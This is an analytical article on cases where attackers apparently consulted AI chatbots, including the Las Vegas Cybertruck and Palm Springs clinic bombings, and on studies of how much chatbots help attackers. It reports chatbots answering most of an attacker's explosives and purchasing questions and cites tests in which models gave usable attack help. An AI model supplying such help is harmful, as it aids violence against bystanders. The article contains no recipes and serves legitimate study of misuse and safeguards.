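# FBI investigations in which attackers used AI chatbots for planning

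## What investigators reported about the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings

In the first half of 2025, two American men died carrying out attacks with explosives in vehicles, and investigators later said both had consulted an AI chatbot while preparing. On 1 January, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. On 17 May, a car bomb gutted a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Nobody else died in either explosion. Both cases have since become part of debates over whether AI makes such attacks easier and what AI companies and governments should do.

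A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that answers typed questions with text generated by an AI model. The stored exchanges, or chat logs, often remain on the user's phone or laptop, and investigators can also obtain them from the company. Companies' safeguards against misuse include training their models to refuse some requests, filtering traffic, banning accounts and sometimes reporting users to the police. Uplift is the help an attacker gets from AI beyond what search engines, books or accomplices would have provided. A log of an attacker's questions is evidence that the attacker used a chatbot, but proving uplift requires more evidence.

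Most of what the public knows about the Palm Springs chats comes from a criminal complaint, the document that opens a US federal prosecution. An agent swears to the facts in an attached affidavit. On the standard form, the agent declares the contents true "to the best of my knowledge and belief", as in *United States of America v. Jaime Tran* (2023), an unrelated hate-crime case in the Central District of California, where prosecutors also brought the Palm Springs charge. The affidavit has to show probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors file it before the defence has had a chance to respond.

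### Las Vegas

Matthew Livelsberger, 37, was a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces who had deployed twice to Afghanistan. On New Year's Day he stopped a rented Cybertruck carrying fireworks and fuel outside the hotel and shot himself just before the truck exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries and the hotel was almost undamaged, according to MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning*. In notes he left, Livelsberger described the explosion as a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country. The authorities concluded that he had acted alone.

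The FBI's main public finding was that the bombing was likely a suicide and that Livelsberger probably had post-traumatic stress disorder, along with family troubles and personal grievances that may have contributed. It announced this within days of the explosion, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*.

The FBI worked on the Las Vegas case, but the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department disclosed Livelsberger's use of ChatGPT at a news conference on 7 January. Sheriff Kevin McMahill described Livelsberger's queries and called the use of AI a "game changer". An agent of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) helped to present other new details, including what might have caused the explosion. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, did not dispute the finding. Its spokesperson said that ChatGPT had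 responded to Livelsberger with public information and warnings, and that the company was helping investigators. Because the police and OpenAI agree that Livelsberger used ChatGPT, that fact is about as well established as it could be without a trial.

Police said the queries covered explosives, ammunition, the sale and legality of fireworks, and how to buy a phone without giving identifying information. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, counted at least 17 prompts within an hour.

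Livelsberger had asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, and a log on his phone showed that he had considered carrying out his plan there, at the Grand Canyon's glass skywalk. Some of his queries may therefore have been for a plan he later dropped. Investigators did not know when or why he changed his mind.

When the police spoke, officials were still unsure what had set off the blast. They suggested that it could have been the muzzle flash of the gun Livelsberger used to kill himself. This uncertainty makes it hard to connect any particular ChatGPT answer to the way the truck exploded. Investigators had yet to recover data from a laptop, a phone and a smartwatch, and they were reviewing a six-page document with the Pentagon's help because some of it might be classified. The Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that police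 described the use of "generative AI including ChatGPT". That phrase could include other programs, but the report names none.

The police showed some of the prompts at the news conference, but Tom's Hardware noted at the time that the police had not released them all. The only suspect was dead, so there was no prosecution that might have made the rest public.

### Palm Springs

The Palm Springs case involved Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, of Twentynine Palms, a California town nearly 60 miles from the clinic, and Daniel Jongyon Park, 32, of Kent, Washington, near Seattle. They met in online forums devoted to antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. Federal officials said both men also held a more extreme view, pro-mortalism, which holds that it is better not to exist.

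The preparations began long before the chats. Park made several online purchases of ammonium nitrate from October 2022 onwards, according to the complaint as summarised in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber*, an Associated Press report by Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025). Ammonium nitrate is an explosive precursor, a chemical with lawful uses that can also be made into an explosive. In January 2025 Park shipped about 180 pounds of it to Bartkus, then travelled to Twentynine Palms and stayed from 25 January to 8 February.

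The fullest official statement of the AI evidence is one sentence in a Justice Department press release of 4 June, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Three days before Park arrived, which would be 22 January, Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions with ammonium nitrate, according to "records from an AI chat application". The department did not explain whether agents had found those records on a device or obtained them from the company. It said only that the first shipments came shortly before Park's trip, so it is also unclear whether the chemicals were shipped before or after Bartkus did this research.

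During the visit, the two men spent time in a detached garage "running experiments", a phrase Ding and colleagues attribute to Bartkus's relatives. Agents who searched the garage after the bombing found large amounts of chemicals used in homemade bombs. If the social media accounts described in *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube* (Looft, Margolin and Kofsky, 2025) were his, Bartkus had experience with explosives by then. In May, days before the attack, Park paid to have another 90 pounds of ammonium nitrate sent to Bartkus.

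At about 11 a.m. on Saturday 17 May, nearly four months after the chats on record, Bartkus detonated a bomb in his car outside the clinic, American Reproductive Centers. The blast killed him, injured four people and threw debris across 250 yards. The Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb* (2025) quotes an FBI official who called the site "probably the largest bombing scene that we've had in Southern California". The clinic was closed, and the embryos in its laboratory survived.

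The FBI led the Palm Springs investigation from the start through its Inland Empire Joint Terrorism Task Force, a regional team of federal, state and local officers that investigates terrorism. By the next day, Akil Davis, head of the FBI's Los Angeles office, was calling the bombing a targeted attack on the clinic. OPB's *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died* (2025) reported that Bartkus had not previously come to the FBI's attention. On 22 May, Davis confirmed that Bartkus had had access to a large quantity of commercially available chemicals. He withheld details of the device because the investigation was ongoing, according to the radio company Audacy.

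Park had already flown to Europe, four days after the bombing. Polish authorities detained him on 30 May, and he tried to harm himself when they confronted him, according to the FBI affidavit. Poland deported him, and agents arrested him on the night of 3 June as he landed at John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York. The next day federal prosecutors announced that they had charged him with providing and attempting to provide material support to terrorists, which carries up to 15 years in prison. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn ordered him held and sent to California.

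Park never stood trial. On 24 June, staff at the Metropolitan Detention Center in Los Angeles found him unresponsive, and he died within hours, apparently by suicide. Mallin and Sarnoff (2025) quote the Bureau of Prisons' account of the attempt to revive him in *Alleged accomplice in California fertility clinic bombing dies in federal custody*.

### Who used the chatbot

The accounts published on and after 4 June disagree about who questioned the chatbot. The Justice Department named only Bartkus, both in the Los Angeles release and in the version its Washington headquarters issued. The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) reports that both men questioned the chatbot and, citing prosecutors, that it helped them devise recipes for explosives. Fox News named Park and said he used the chatbot "just days before the attack".

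The affidavit that FBI special agent Andrew Bland wrote in support of the complaint should settle who the user was. The reports that follow it most closely point to Bartkus. Ding and colleagues, citing the complaint, write that Bartkus put the questions to an AI chat application three days before Park's visit. The Los Angeles Times, also citing the complaint, reports that Bartkus researched the same subject that day, but does not mention AI. Together with the department's wording, these reports are good evidence that Bartkus was the user on 22 January.

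Fox News also cited the complaint, but its version is hard to reconcile with the others. The reporter probably confused two events in the complaint, one that took place three days before Park's arrival and another, the last purchase of ammonium nitrate, that took place days before the bombing. Fox also reported that agents found six packages of explosive materials in Park's home. That detail looks garbled too, because the Los Angeles Times quotes Davis as describing six packages that Park had shipped to Bartkus.

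The New York Times report that both suspects used the chatbot is harder to discount. The paper quoted one of the chatbot's replies, which the press release does not include, so it evidently had a fuller source. CNBC, citing federal authorities, also described both suspects as users. Park may have taken part in other sessions, perhaps during the two weeks he spent in Bartkus's house, or the two men may have discussed the questions from a distance. "The suspects" may also have been shorthand for a plot with two people in it. The only chat with a published date took place before Park arrived, and no account gives a date for any session in which he joined. Park's own use of the chatbot is therefore plausible but poorly documented.

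The accounts also differ on what the chatbot contributed, and this difference matters more for the later argument about uplift. The Justice Department's word, "researched", describes what Bartkus did, whereas The New York Times, paraphrasing prosecutors, wrote that the chatbot "helped them devise recipes". Investigators found several written recipes at Bartkus's home, according to The New York Times, and handwritten notes containing recipes at Park's, according to Ding and colleagues. None of the reports traces a particular recipe to a particular answer from the chatbot. Davis compared one recipe in Park's notes to the one behind the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which is decades older than any chatbot of this kind.

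Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot. The Justice Department's Los Angeles release, updated on 7 November 2025, refers only to "an AI chat application". In July 2026, *Incident 1104* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still described the program as "unnamed" and listed the developer only as "large language model developers". The entry attributes the chatbot's use to both men, but it is not independent evidence because it draws on the Justice Department, CNBC and the New York Times.

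In the Las Vegas case, reporters could ask OpenAI how its chatbot had responded and whether it had given warnings. Because the program in the Palm Springs case has not been named, no company has had to give such an account, and outsiders cannot tell which safeguards the program had or whether any of them worked.

### Allegations that no court tested

The evidence linking the chats to the bomb is incomplete. The questions of 22 January and the charge against Park both concerned ammonium nitrate, but the analysis of the blast site showed only that it could have been part of the explosive. Ding and colleagues report that, according to the complaint, its presence could not be "conclusively established". Davis told reporters on 4 June that the FBI was still waiting for results on the precursor chemicals that Park had sent.

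Officials spoke with more confidence in public. In the Justice Department's release, Davis referred to "Mr. Park's contribution to the destructive device detonated on May 17". He may well have been right, given the quantities that Park had shipped and the chemicals in the garage. But if the bomb contained something else, the recorded chats were about an explosive that Bartkus did not use. They would then be evidence of his intentions but would not explain the bomb he used.

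The Justice Department's announcement included the usual caution that a complaint "is merely an allegation" and that a defendant is innocent until proven guilty. A trial or guilty plea would normally have followed and made the evidence more reliable. Defence lawyers could have asked for the complete chat logs, questioned how agents had attributed them to one man or the other, and called their own explosives experts. Park's lawyer had reserved the right to a probable cause hearing in California, but Park died three weeks after his arrest. Bartkus, the only person whom every close reading of the complaint identifies as the user, had died in the explosion.

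Davis said on 4 June that agents were "developing new leads in this case moment by moment", according to Kari, who covered the case for the Long Beach Post. The reports differ on the charges against Park. Mallin and Sarnoff describe them as terrorism and conspiracy to manufacture an unregistered device, while the Justice Department listed only material support.

Even a trial might not have established what the chatbot told Bartkus or whether he learned anything from it. The material support charge depended on the chemicals Park had bought and shipped and on what he knew when he sent them, so prosecutors could have proved it without answering those questions about the chatbot.

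## Other cases and how often chatbots appear in attack plots

WIRED reported in January 2025 that the US Department of Homeland Security had warned in memos before the Las Vegas bombing that extremists were turning to AI for help with bomb-making and tactics. The later cases only partly fit that warning. One man said that AI had taught him which chemicals to mix. In other cases, a chatbot was used only after the bomb was in place, or prosecutors used old chats to show what a defendant had been thinking.

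### A guilty plea in New York

The closest parallel to the two bombings of 2025 is a New York case that injured nobody. Officers arrested Michael Gann, 55, in Manhattan on 5 June 2025 and found a homemade bomb on him. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *New York Man Charged For Making And Attempting To Use Improvised Explosive Devices* (2025), alleged that he bought precursor chemicals online in May, built at least seven devices, left at least five on the roofs of apartment buildings in SoHo, and threw another onto the subway tracks on the Williamsburg Bridge. The FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Force in New York worked on the case, and a witness phoned Gann while agents listened in, according to an NBC News report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

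Gann pleaded guilty, so his case is better established than Palm Springs, where both suspects died before trial. But the evidence that he used AI is weaker. It consists of his statement to investigators that he had used AI to learn which chemicals to use and mix, as reported in CBS News' *Man convicted of making explosives, throwing one onto NYC subway tracks*. CBS does not name the program or cite any chat logs.

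His plea does not confirm that statement, because none of the charges depended on where he had learned to make explosives. He was also unreliable. Prosecutors say he lied after his arrest when he said he had thrown his chemicals and shotgun shells into a dumpster. He also said he had only been trying to make pyrotechnics, but a witness told the FBI that Gann had complained of "a problem going on in the neighborhood" while mixing the explosives, then pointed to a Jewish school. The detail about AI is still probably true, because he had no obvious reason to invent it.

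The U.S. Attorney's Office did not mention AI in its announcement. It quoted thirteen of Gann's internet searches, several of them about explosive mixtures. He had therefore looked up much the same subject with an ordinary search engine, and no published information shows what he learned from those searches and what he learned from AI. A list of AI cases compiled from Justice Department press releases would also have missed this one.

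### Help after the fact at MacDill

On 11 March 2026 a 911 caller reported a bomb at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida, but investigators searched and found nothing. Five days later an unexploded bomb, which officials called "viable", was found at the base's visitor centre. Federal prosecutors accuse Alen Zheng, 20, of planting it. He had flown to China with his sister, Ann Mary Zheng, 27, before it was found. She returned on 17 March, and prosecutors charged her with tampering with evidence and helping him after the fact.

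Her alleged questions to ChatGPT all concerned the escape. According to Blaze Media's *Suspect consults ChatGPT after brother allegedly plants bomb* (2026), prosecutors say she asked how to get a Chinese visa, how her brother's belongings could be transferred to her, and which schools in China he might attend. Thousands of people with no connection to a crime presumably ask similar questions. Hers may help to prove that she knew what her brother had done and meant to help him, but the reported allegations don't connect a chatbot with making or placing the bomb. A careless count of bomb cases involving chatbots would still group MacDill with Palm Springs.

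### Chats as evidence of state of mind

The Palisades Fire prosecution is further still from attack planning. The ATF led the investigation, not the FBI, and an ATF agent swore the affidavit behind the *Criminal Complaint* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The agent alleged that Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, deliberately lit a brush fire above Los Angeles just after midnight on 1 January 2025, hours before the Las Vegas explosion. Firefighters suppressed it within a day or so, but it smouldered underground among the roots until high winds revived it on 7 January as the Palisades Fire, which devastated part of the city.

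The affidavit cites three of Rinderknecht's exchanges with ChatGPT:

- In July 2024 he asked for a painting in which a forest burns and a crowd flees, while the rich watch from behind a wall and laugh.
- In November 2024 he told ChatGPT that he had burned his Bible and felt liberated.
- On the night of the fire, during his call to 911, he asked whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. ChatGPT answered yes and explained why.

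None of these is a request for help starting a fire. The agent took the cigarette question as an attempt to plant an innocent explanation, partly because Rinderknecht was recording his phone's screen as he typed it. But someone who really had dropped a cigarette might have asked the same question. So the agent's interpretation depends on other evidence, mainly the investigators' finding that the weather and the fire's rapid growth ruled out smoking as the cause.

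The case rested mainly on physical evidence. Location data put Rinderknecht's phone within about 40 feet of where the fire began, and the available phone records showed nobody else nearby. The chats served much the same purpose as his Google records. Those records showed that in the four days before the fire, he listened to a French song nine times and watched its video, in which the singer sets things alight, three times. Prosecutors have long used search and viewing histories in this way, and they now use chat logs too.

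Jurors at the June 2026 trial heard that Rinderknecht had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for images of a city engulfed in flames and floods. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that he swore at the chatbot when it told him the scenes were too violent. ChatGPT was objecting to violent pictures requested months before the fire, so its responses are poor evidence of how the same safeguards would handle someone planning an attack.

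### Shootings and school attacks

Local or foreign police handled several other prominent cases, which involved guns or knives. State prosecutors charged the gunman in the April 2025 Florida State University shooting, which killed two people, with murder. His alleged use of ChatGPT later led Florida to take legal action against OpenAI. In Canada, the perpetrator of a deadly school shooting in February 2026 allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand, according to Breaking Defense (2026), which could mean anything from asking tactical questions to discussing personal problems.

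ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a 16-year-old who attacked a Finnish school in May 2025 had spent months using a chatbot to refine his manifesto and his plans. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) describes what appears to be the same attack. The boy stabbed three female students and had allegedly shared a manifesto on WhatsApp saying he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". He gave no political motive. A stabbing takes no technical instruction, so the chatbot did not give him the kind of knowledge at issue in Palm Springs.

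### The count by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has made the most systematic attempt to gather such cases. Its paper *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, published on 28 October 2026, reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. It also analyses twelve violent plots "supported by AI chatbots". The introduction gives both numbers without reconciling them, so the figure should be read as about a dozen.

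The three researchers focused on operational use, meaning the use of generative AI to prepare an attack. They set aside the much larger number of extremists who use it to make or spread propaganda. By that standard, the Palm Springs and Las Vegas bombings are clear candidates. The Palisades chats would not qualify, nor would the MacDill questions, which were asked too late to help with preparation.

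Even within these limits, the evidence is uneven, though a tally would count each case equally. The study opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police there said he "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning" of it. Both the plan and the use of AI are allegations, and the police gave no details of either. In Las Vegas, by contrast, the police and OpenAI agree that the attacker used ChatGPT.

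The geographical limit matters too. ICCT cites a Cambridge University project whose researchers interviewed militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they "use it a lot". Interviews can reach people who have never been arrested, most of whom a list of known plots would miss. The militants may be exaggerating how modern they are, but if their account is roughly right, much of the operational use of chatbots is happening where European and North American police records would not pick it up.

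### What the counts can and cannot show

A list of a dozen plots shows that people preparing attacks use chatbots, in more than one country and for more than one kind of attack. It gives a minimum number of cases but not a rate, because nobody has published the number of plots in which investigators looked for chatbot use and found none.

Europol's figures are not enough to show what share of attack plots involve chatbots. Cook reports that the EU police agency recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of them foiled or failed, and 486 arrests of terrorism suspects. If all eleven of ICCT's plots had been among those 45 attacks, chatbots would have featured in roughly a quarter of them. The true overlap is almost certainly smaller, because ICCT's count also includes North America and most of 2026. But eleven is a minimum, and police may not have examined every suspect's chats or disclosed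 what they found. The two counts also use different definitions. ICCT includes "extremist" plots as well as terrorist ones, while Europol keeps no statistics on violence without a clear ideology, which officials call nihilistic violent extremism. The Finnish stabbing appears to be an example.

A reliable rate would still need a baseline for comparison, because so many people now use chatbots for everyday questions. Suppose a quarter of a country's people use chatbots, plotters use them at the same rate, and chatbots don't help attackers at all. Police who searched the phones of 40 plotters would expect to find chatbot use on about 10. If public use then doubled, they would expect to find it on 20, and newspapers could truthfully report that the number of attackers using AI had doubled, although the danger hadn't changed. Real plotters would probably use chatbots more than the general public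 even if chatbots didn't help them, because about a third of the people arrested in the EU were under 18, and teenagers are likely to use chatbots more than older adults do.

Questions about explosives are more telling than the presence of a chatbot app, but interpreting them still requires knowing how many people ask similar questions out of curiosity, for a chemistry course or for a novel, and never hurt anyone. Only AI companies could estimate that number, using their own traffic.

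The way investigators work also pushes the count up. After the Las Vegas news conference, detectives had good reason to check suspects' phones for chatbots, and reporters to put the findings in headlines. Chat logs are dated and written in the suspect's own words, while a library book or a conversation with a friend leaves much less evidence. Chatbots will therefore tend to look more important than older sources of information, even when an attacker relied on both. ICCT's count begins in 2025, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. A count for 2021 would have been close to zero simply because hardly anyone had such a program.

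Some plotters give up before anyone notices them, and some of those may have stopped because a chatbot refused to help. Abandoned plans like these produce no arrest or affidavit, so they never appear on a list of cases. A count of known plots therefore cannot show how often safeguards succeed, since it includes only cases in which they did not stop the person from going further.

The known cases also exclude plotters who used AI and escaped detection, and their number could grow. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, considers how future AI could raise the risk of bombings, either by making plotters more skilled or by making them harder to detect. If plotters became harder to detect, the number of known AI-assisted plots might fall while the real number rose.

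Researchers could better estimate how often chatbots appear in attack plots by examining every terrorism arrest in one country over a fixed period. For each arrest, they would record whether police had examined the suspect's devices and which sources of information the suspect had used, including search engines, manuals and other people. A list of AI plots would include Gann because he asked AI about chemicals, but this method would also count him as a search engine user because prosecutors quoted his searches.

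## Did the chatbots make the attacks easier?

Sheriff McMahill told reporters that the Las Vegas bombing was the first incident he knew of on US soil "where ChatGPT is utilized to help an individual build a particular device", according to CBS News. Prosecutors made a similar claim about the Palm Springs recipes, while OpenAI said ChatGPT had given Livelsberger public information along with warnings. All of these statements could be true, because public information can still help someone, so the disagreement is over how much the chatbots helped.

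People who think chatbots helped the attackers a lot can argue that they save work, even if they reveal no secrets. An attacker has to find scattered facts, work out which ones apply, and fit them to the materials and time available. A chatbot can do much of that work in one conversation and then answer follow-up questions. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that generative AI lets extremists research targets and attack methods at a level that search engines did not allow.

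Sceptics reply that the information was easy to find, that the attackers had relevant skills and materials before they consulted a chatbot, and that most of the work of a bombing is done away from a screen. The two sides disagree about whether the chatbots supplied anything a search would not have, whether speed alone counts as uplift, and whether a chatbot is much help to an attacker who already has relevant skills.

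### Public information, delivered quickly

A reporter asked ChatGPT Livelsberger's 22 questions for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). ChatGPT answered 21 in depth, in under eight minutes total, and refused to answer one about setting off the explosive.

The experts the paper consulted disagreed about what this meant. Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University, who studies how societies adopt new technology, saw nothing in the exchanges that Livelsberger couldn't have found elsewhere. He would have worried if ChatGPT had supplied hard-to-get information about biological weapons. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, said that people could have asked the same question about public libraries decades ago. But he added that with a search engine, Livelsberger would have had to sort through results and read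 documents himself. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought a model should refuse questions like some of these. Her objection holds even if ChatGPT didn't make the attack any easier, because a program that gives out information its developer has forbidden has a faulty safeguard.

The newspaper did not time a second reporter answering the same 22 questions with a search engine, so its test had no comparison. Several of the questions, such as those about the legality of fireworks, would have taken little time to look up. Outsiders also can't compare the answers Livelsberger received with search results because, according to Information Age, the police released none of ChatGPT's responses.

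Whether speed counts as uplift depends partly on the definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes uplift as a change in capability or performance, a broad sense common in AI evaluation. Finishing the same research sooner would qualify. The US Government Accountability Office has also stressed speed, remarking that the information was not new but was assembled in hours. It is harder to determine whether the hours saved changed the attack.

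ChatGPT might have made the Las Vegas attack easier. Livelsberger questioned it on 27 December, five days before the explosion and a day before he rented the truck. A slower search could have delayed him or given him time to reconsider, but he could probably have answered most of the questions in an afternoon without it. In Palm Springs, the recorded chats took place nearly four months before the bombing, so saving a few hours in January can hardly have mattered. If the chatbot made a difference there, it probably did so by giving Bartkus a better answer than he would have found himself.

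Some evidence suggests that chatbots do give such answers. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation in London, put almost 2,500 single questions to 27 AI models and judged that about a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), its report on the test, also gives a refusal rate of around 80% for questions about explosives, far higher than for questions about firearms or knives. The one-third figure covers every kind of weapon, so the share for explosives alone could be much lower. The test also used models from 2026, including two with their safety controls removed. The main limitation is that the test rated the text of the answers and did not measure whether anyone who read them could do more than someone with a search engine.

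### What the attackers already knew and had

Livelsberger was a Green Beret, a member of the US Army's Special Forces, so he already had experience with weapons. But a soldier's training doesn't necessarily cover what a civilian can lawfully buy in Colorado or Arizona, and many of his questions were about that. He also looked into how much explosive he would need, which is closer to the technical help McMahill had in mind. Police said the truck held racing fuel, fireworks and shotgun shells, all ordinary consumer goods. The published evidence is consistent with Livelsberger using ChatGPT to fill some gaps in his knowledge, many of them about where to buy things and what was legal.

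Bartkus also had experience. After the bombing, unnamed law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that he was a longtime rocket builder and was skilled in assembling explosive devices. He may have gained some of that skill in the garage experiments that followed his chats, although a longtime interest in rockets must have begun earlier.

Park's first recorded purchase of ammonium nitrate was in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have given him the idea of buying it. He had been making purchases for more than two years when his associate Bartkus questioned a chatbot. According to Ding and colleagues, Bartkus's questions centred on creating the most powerful blast, so he was asking how to get more from a material that Park already had.

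The written recipes that investigators found in both men's homes could support either side. The men had little need for a chatbot if they copied the recipes from manuals or websites before January 2025, but if they wrote them down during or after chats, the recipes are what prosecutors meant by the chatbot's help. No published account gives the recipes' dates or sources. Davis, the FBI's Los Angeles chief, was discussing the difficulty of spotting people whom no agency was tracking when he said he was troubled that the two "could on their own put together such a destructive device". The remark sounds like the sceptics' view, but he was not comparing a chatbot with other sources.

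Experience reduces the need for basic instruction, but it can make a chatbot more useful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of AI's biological capabilities, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The same could be true of someone who builds rockets, although his skills would also make it more likely that he could have managed without the chatbot.

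### The but-for test

The AI Incident Database decides what to include using a but-for test, which requires that the AI system played an important part in the chain of events, such that the specific harm would not have occurred without it. The editor's note on its Las Vegas entry, AI Incident Database's *Incident 886*, explains this test and acknowledges that the case may not meet it, because ChatGPT's role "appears to be secondary". The database included the case anyway, as one of the first prominent ones to link generative AI with the planning of a violent event. The entry for Palm Springs refers readers to the same note. The inclusion of these bombings in the database is therefore not a finding that a chatbot caused either one.

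Both attacks would probably have gone ahead without a chatbot. Livelsberger had weapons experience and used goods that anyone could buy. The Palm Springs pair had the main chemical and a shared cause, and prosecutors say their plot lasted more than a year.

The chatbots could still have helped the attackers, because the but-for test covers only whether a chatbot was necessary. Suppose a man could have learned something equally well from a chatbot or a library book, and he asked the chatbot. He learned it from the chatbot, but the chatbot was not a but-for cause of what he did, because he would otherwise have read the book.

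The answer also depends on whether the harm is described as a bombing or as a bombing this powerful. Bartkus would likely have bombed Palm Springs without the January chats, but his bomb might have been weaker without them if the chatbot told him something that made it stronger. To find out whether it did, investigators would have to compare the chatbot's answers with the recipes and with the bomb itself, but the analysis of the blast site left the bomb's composition uncertain.

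### What former Boko Haram members described

Boko Haram was making bombs long before chatbots existed, so its former members' accounts are directly relevant to whether chatbots help experienced attackers. The Cambridge interviews that ICCT cited come from Antonia Juelich's report *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, published on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Juelich, who had worked on the group for almost a decade, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria.

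News outlets disagree about when she held them. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) dates the latest to mid-2025, which supports the earlier range. So much of the testimony probably concerns older, weaker models than those now on sale.

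The former members said AI had improved skills the group already had. One said they had learned from AI which chemicals would make an explosion "heavier". Another recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said the group had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. A former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If he was right, a chatbot could help even a competent bomb-maker, who would need fewer dangerous tests.

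But the interviews cannot show how much of the improvement came from AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* notes that Juelich's study does not measure the gain or claim that AI enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State visited the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train commanders in using AI. The operatives could also have taught bomb-making in person, which might explain the bigger explosions. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* points out that Boko Haram could also draw on the internet and on foreign and local expertise.

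Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported the early findings of his own research. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) was more sceptical, arguing that terrorists had been relatively slow to adopt generative AI and had experimented with it mainly to improve existing activities. Juelich's evidence suggests faster adoption, but the gains her interviewees described were mostly improvements to what their organisation already did. That organisation also had dedicated AI units, paid subscriptions and trained users, while Livelsberger, whom the authorities believe acted alone, had nothing comparable.

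### What controlled trials can measure

A controlled trial can measure how much a chatbot helps by comparing people who have one with people who have only the internet. No public trial appears to have covered conventional explosives. The closest trials covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the most realistic one took place in a biology laboratory.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher. The people who assessed their samples did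 not know who had used a chatbot.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with chatbots did so (5.2%), and so did five without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The chatbot group did better on some other measures:

- In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. They also got there about six days sooner.
- A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
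- When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots got in the way, to 2.62.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit because so few people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed. Their results are better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one, and they apply to novices using mid-2025 models.

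A chatbot could noticeably increase the number of successful attacks and still fail the but-for test in most of them. If the estimate of 1.42 were exact, and chatbots never turned a success into a failure, about 100 of every 142 people who succeeded with a chatbot would have succeeded without one, so only about 30% of the successes would have depended on it. The ratio would have to pass two before a given success was more likely than not to depend on the chatbot.

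The trial is also a reason to be careful with testimony like that of the former Boko Haram members. Over the weeks, participants without chatbots became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with chatbots became less convinced that they were helping. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

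The benefit looks much larger for tasks that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. If bombings follow the same pattern, chatbots would help more with questions like Livelsberger's about products, quantities and laws than with experiments like Bartkus and Park's in the garage, which were closer to hands-on laboratory work.

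Good instructions from a chatbot do not guarantee a better attack plan. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for an exercise, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only a search engine. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. They judged the model's instruction to be of expert standard in 69% of the chemical cases, but the chemical plans written with the model were no better technically than those written with a search engine. The model met the study's full threshold for uplift only for radiological weapons. A detailed chatbot answer therefore does not by itself show that an attacker became more capable.

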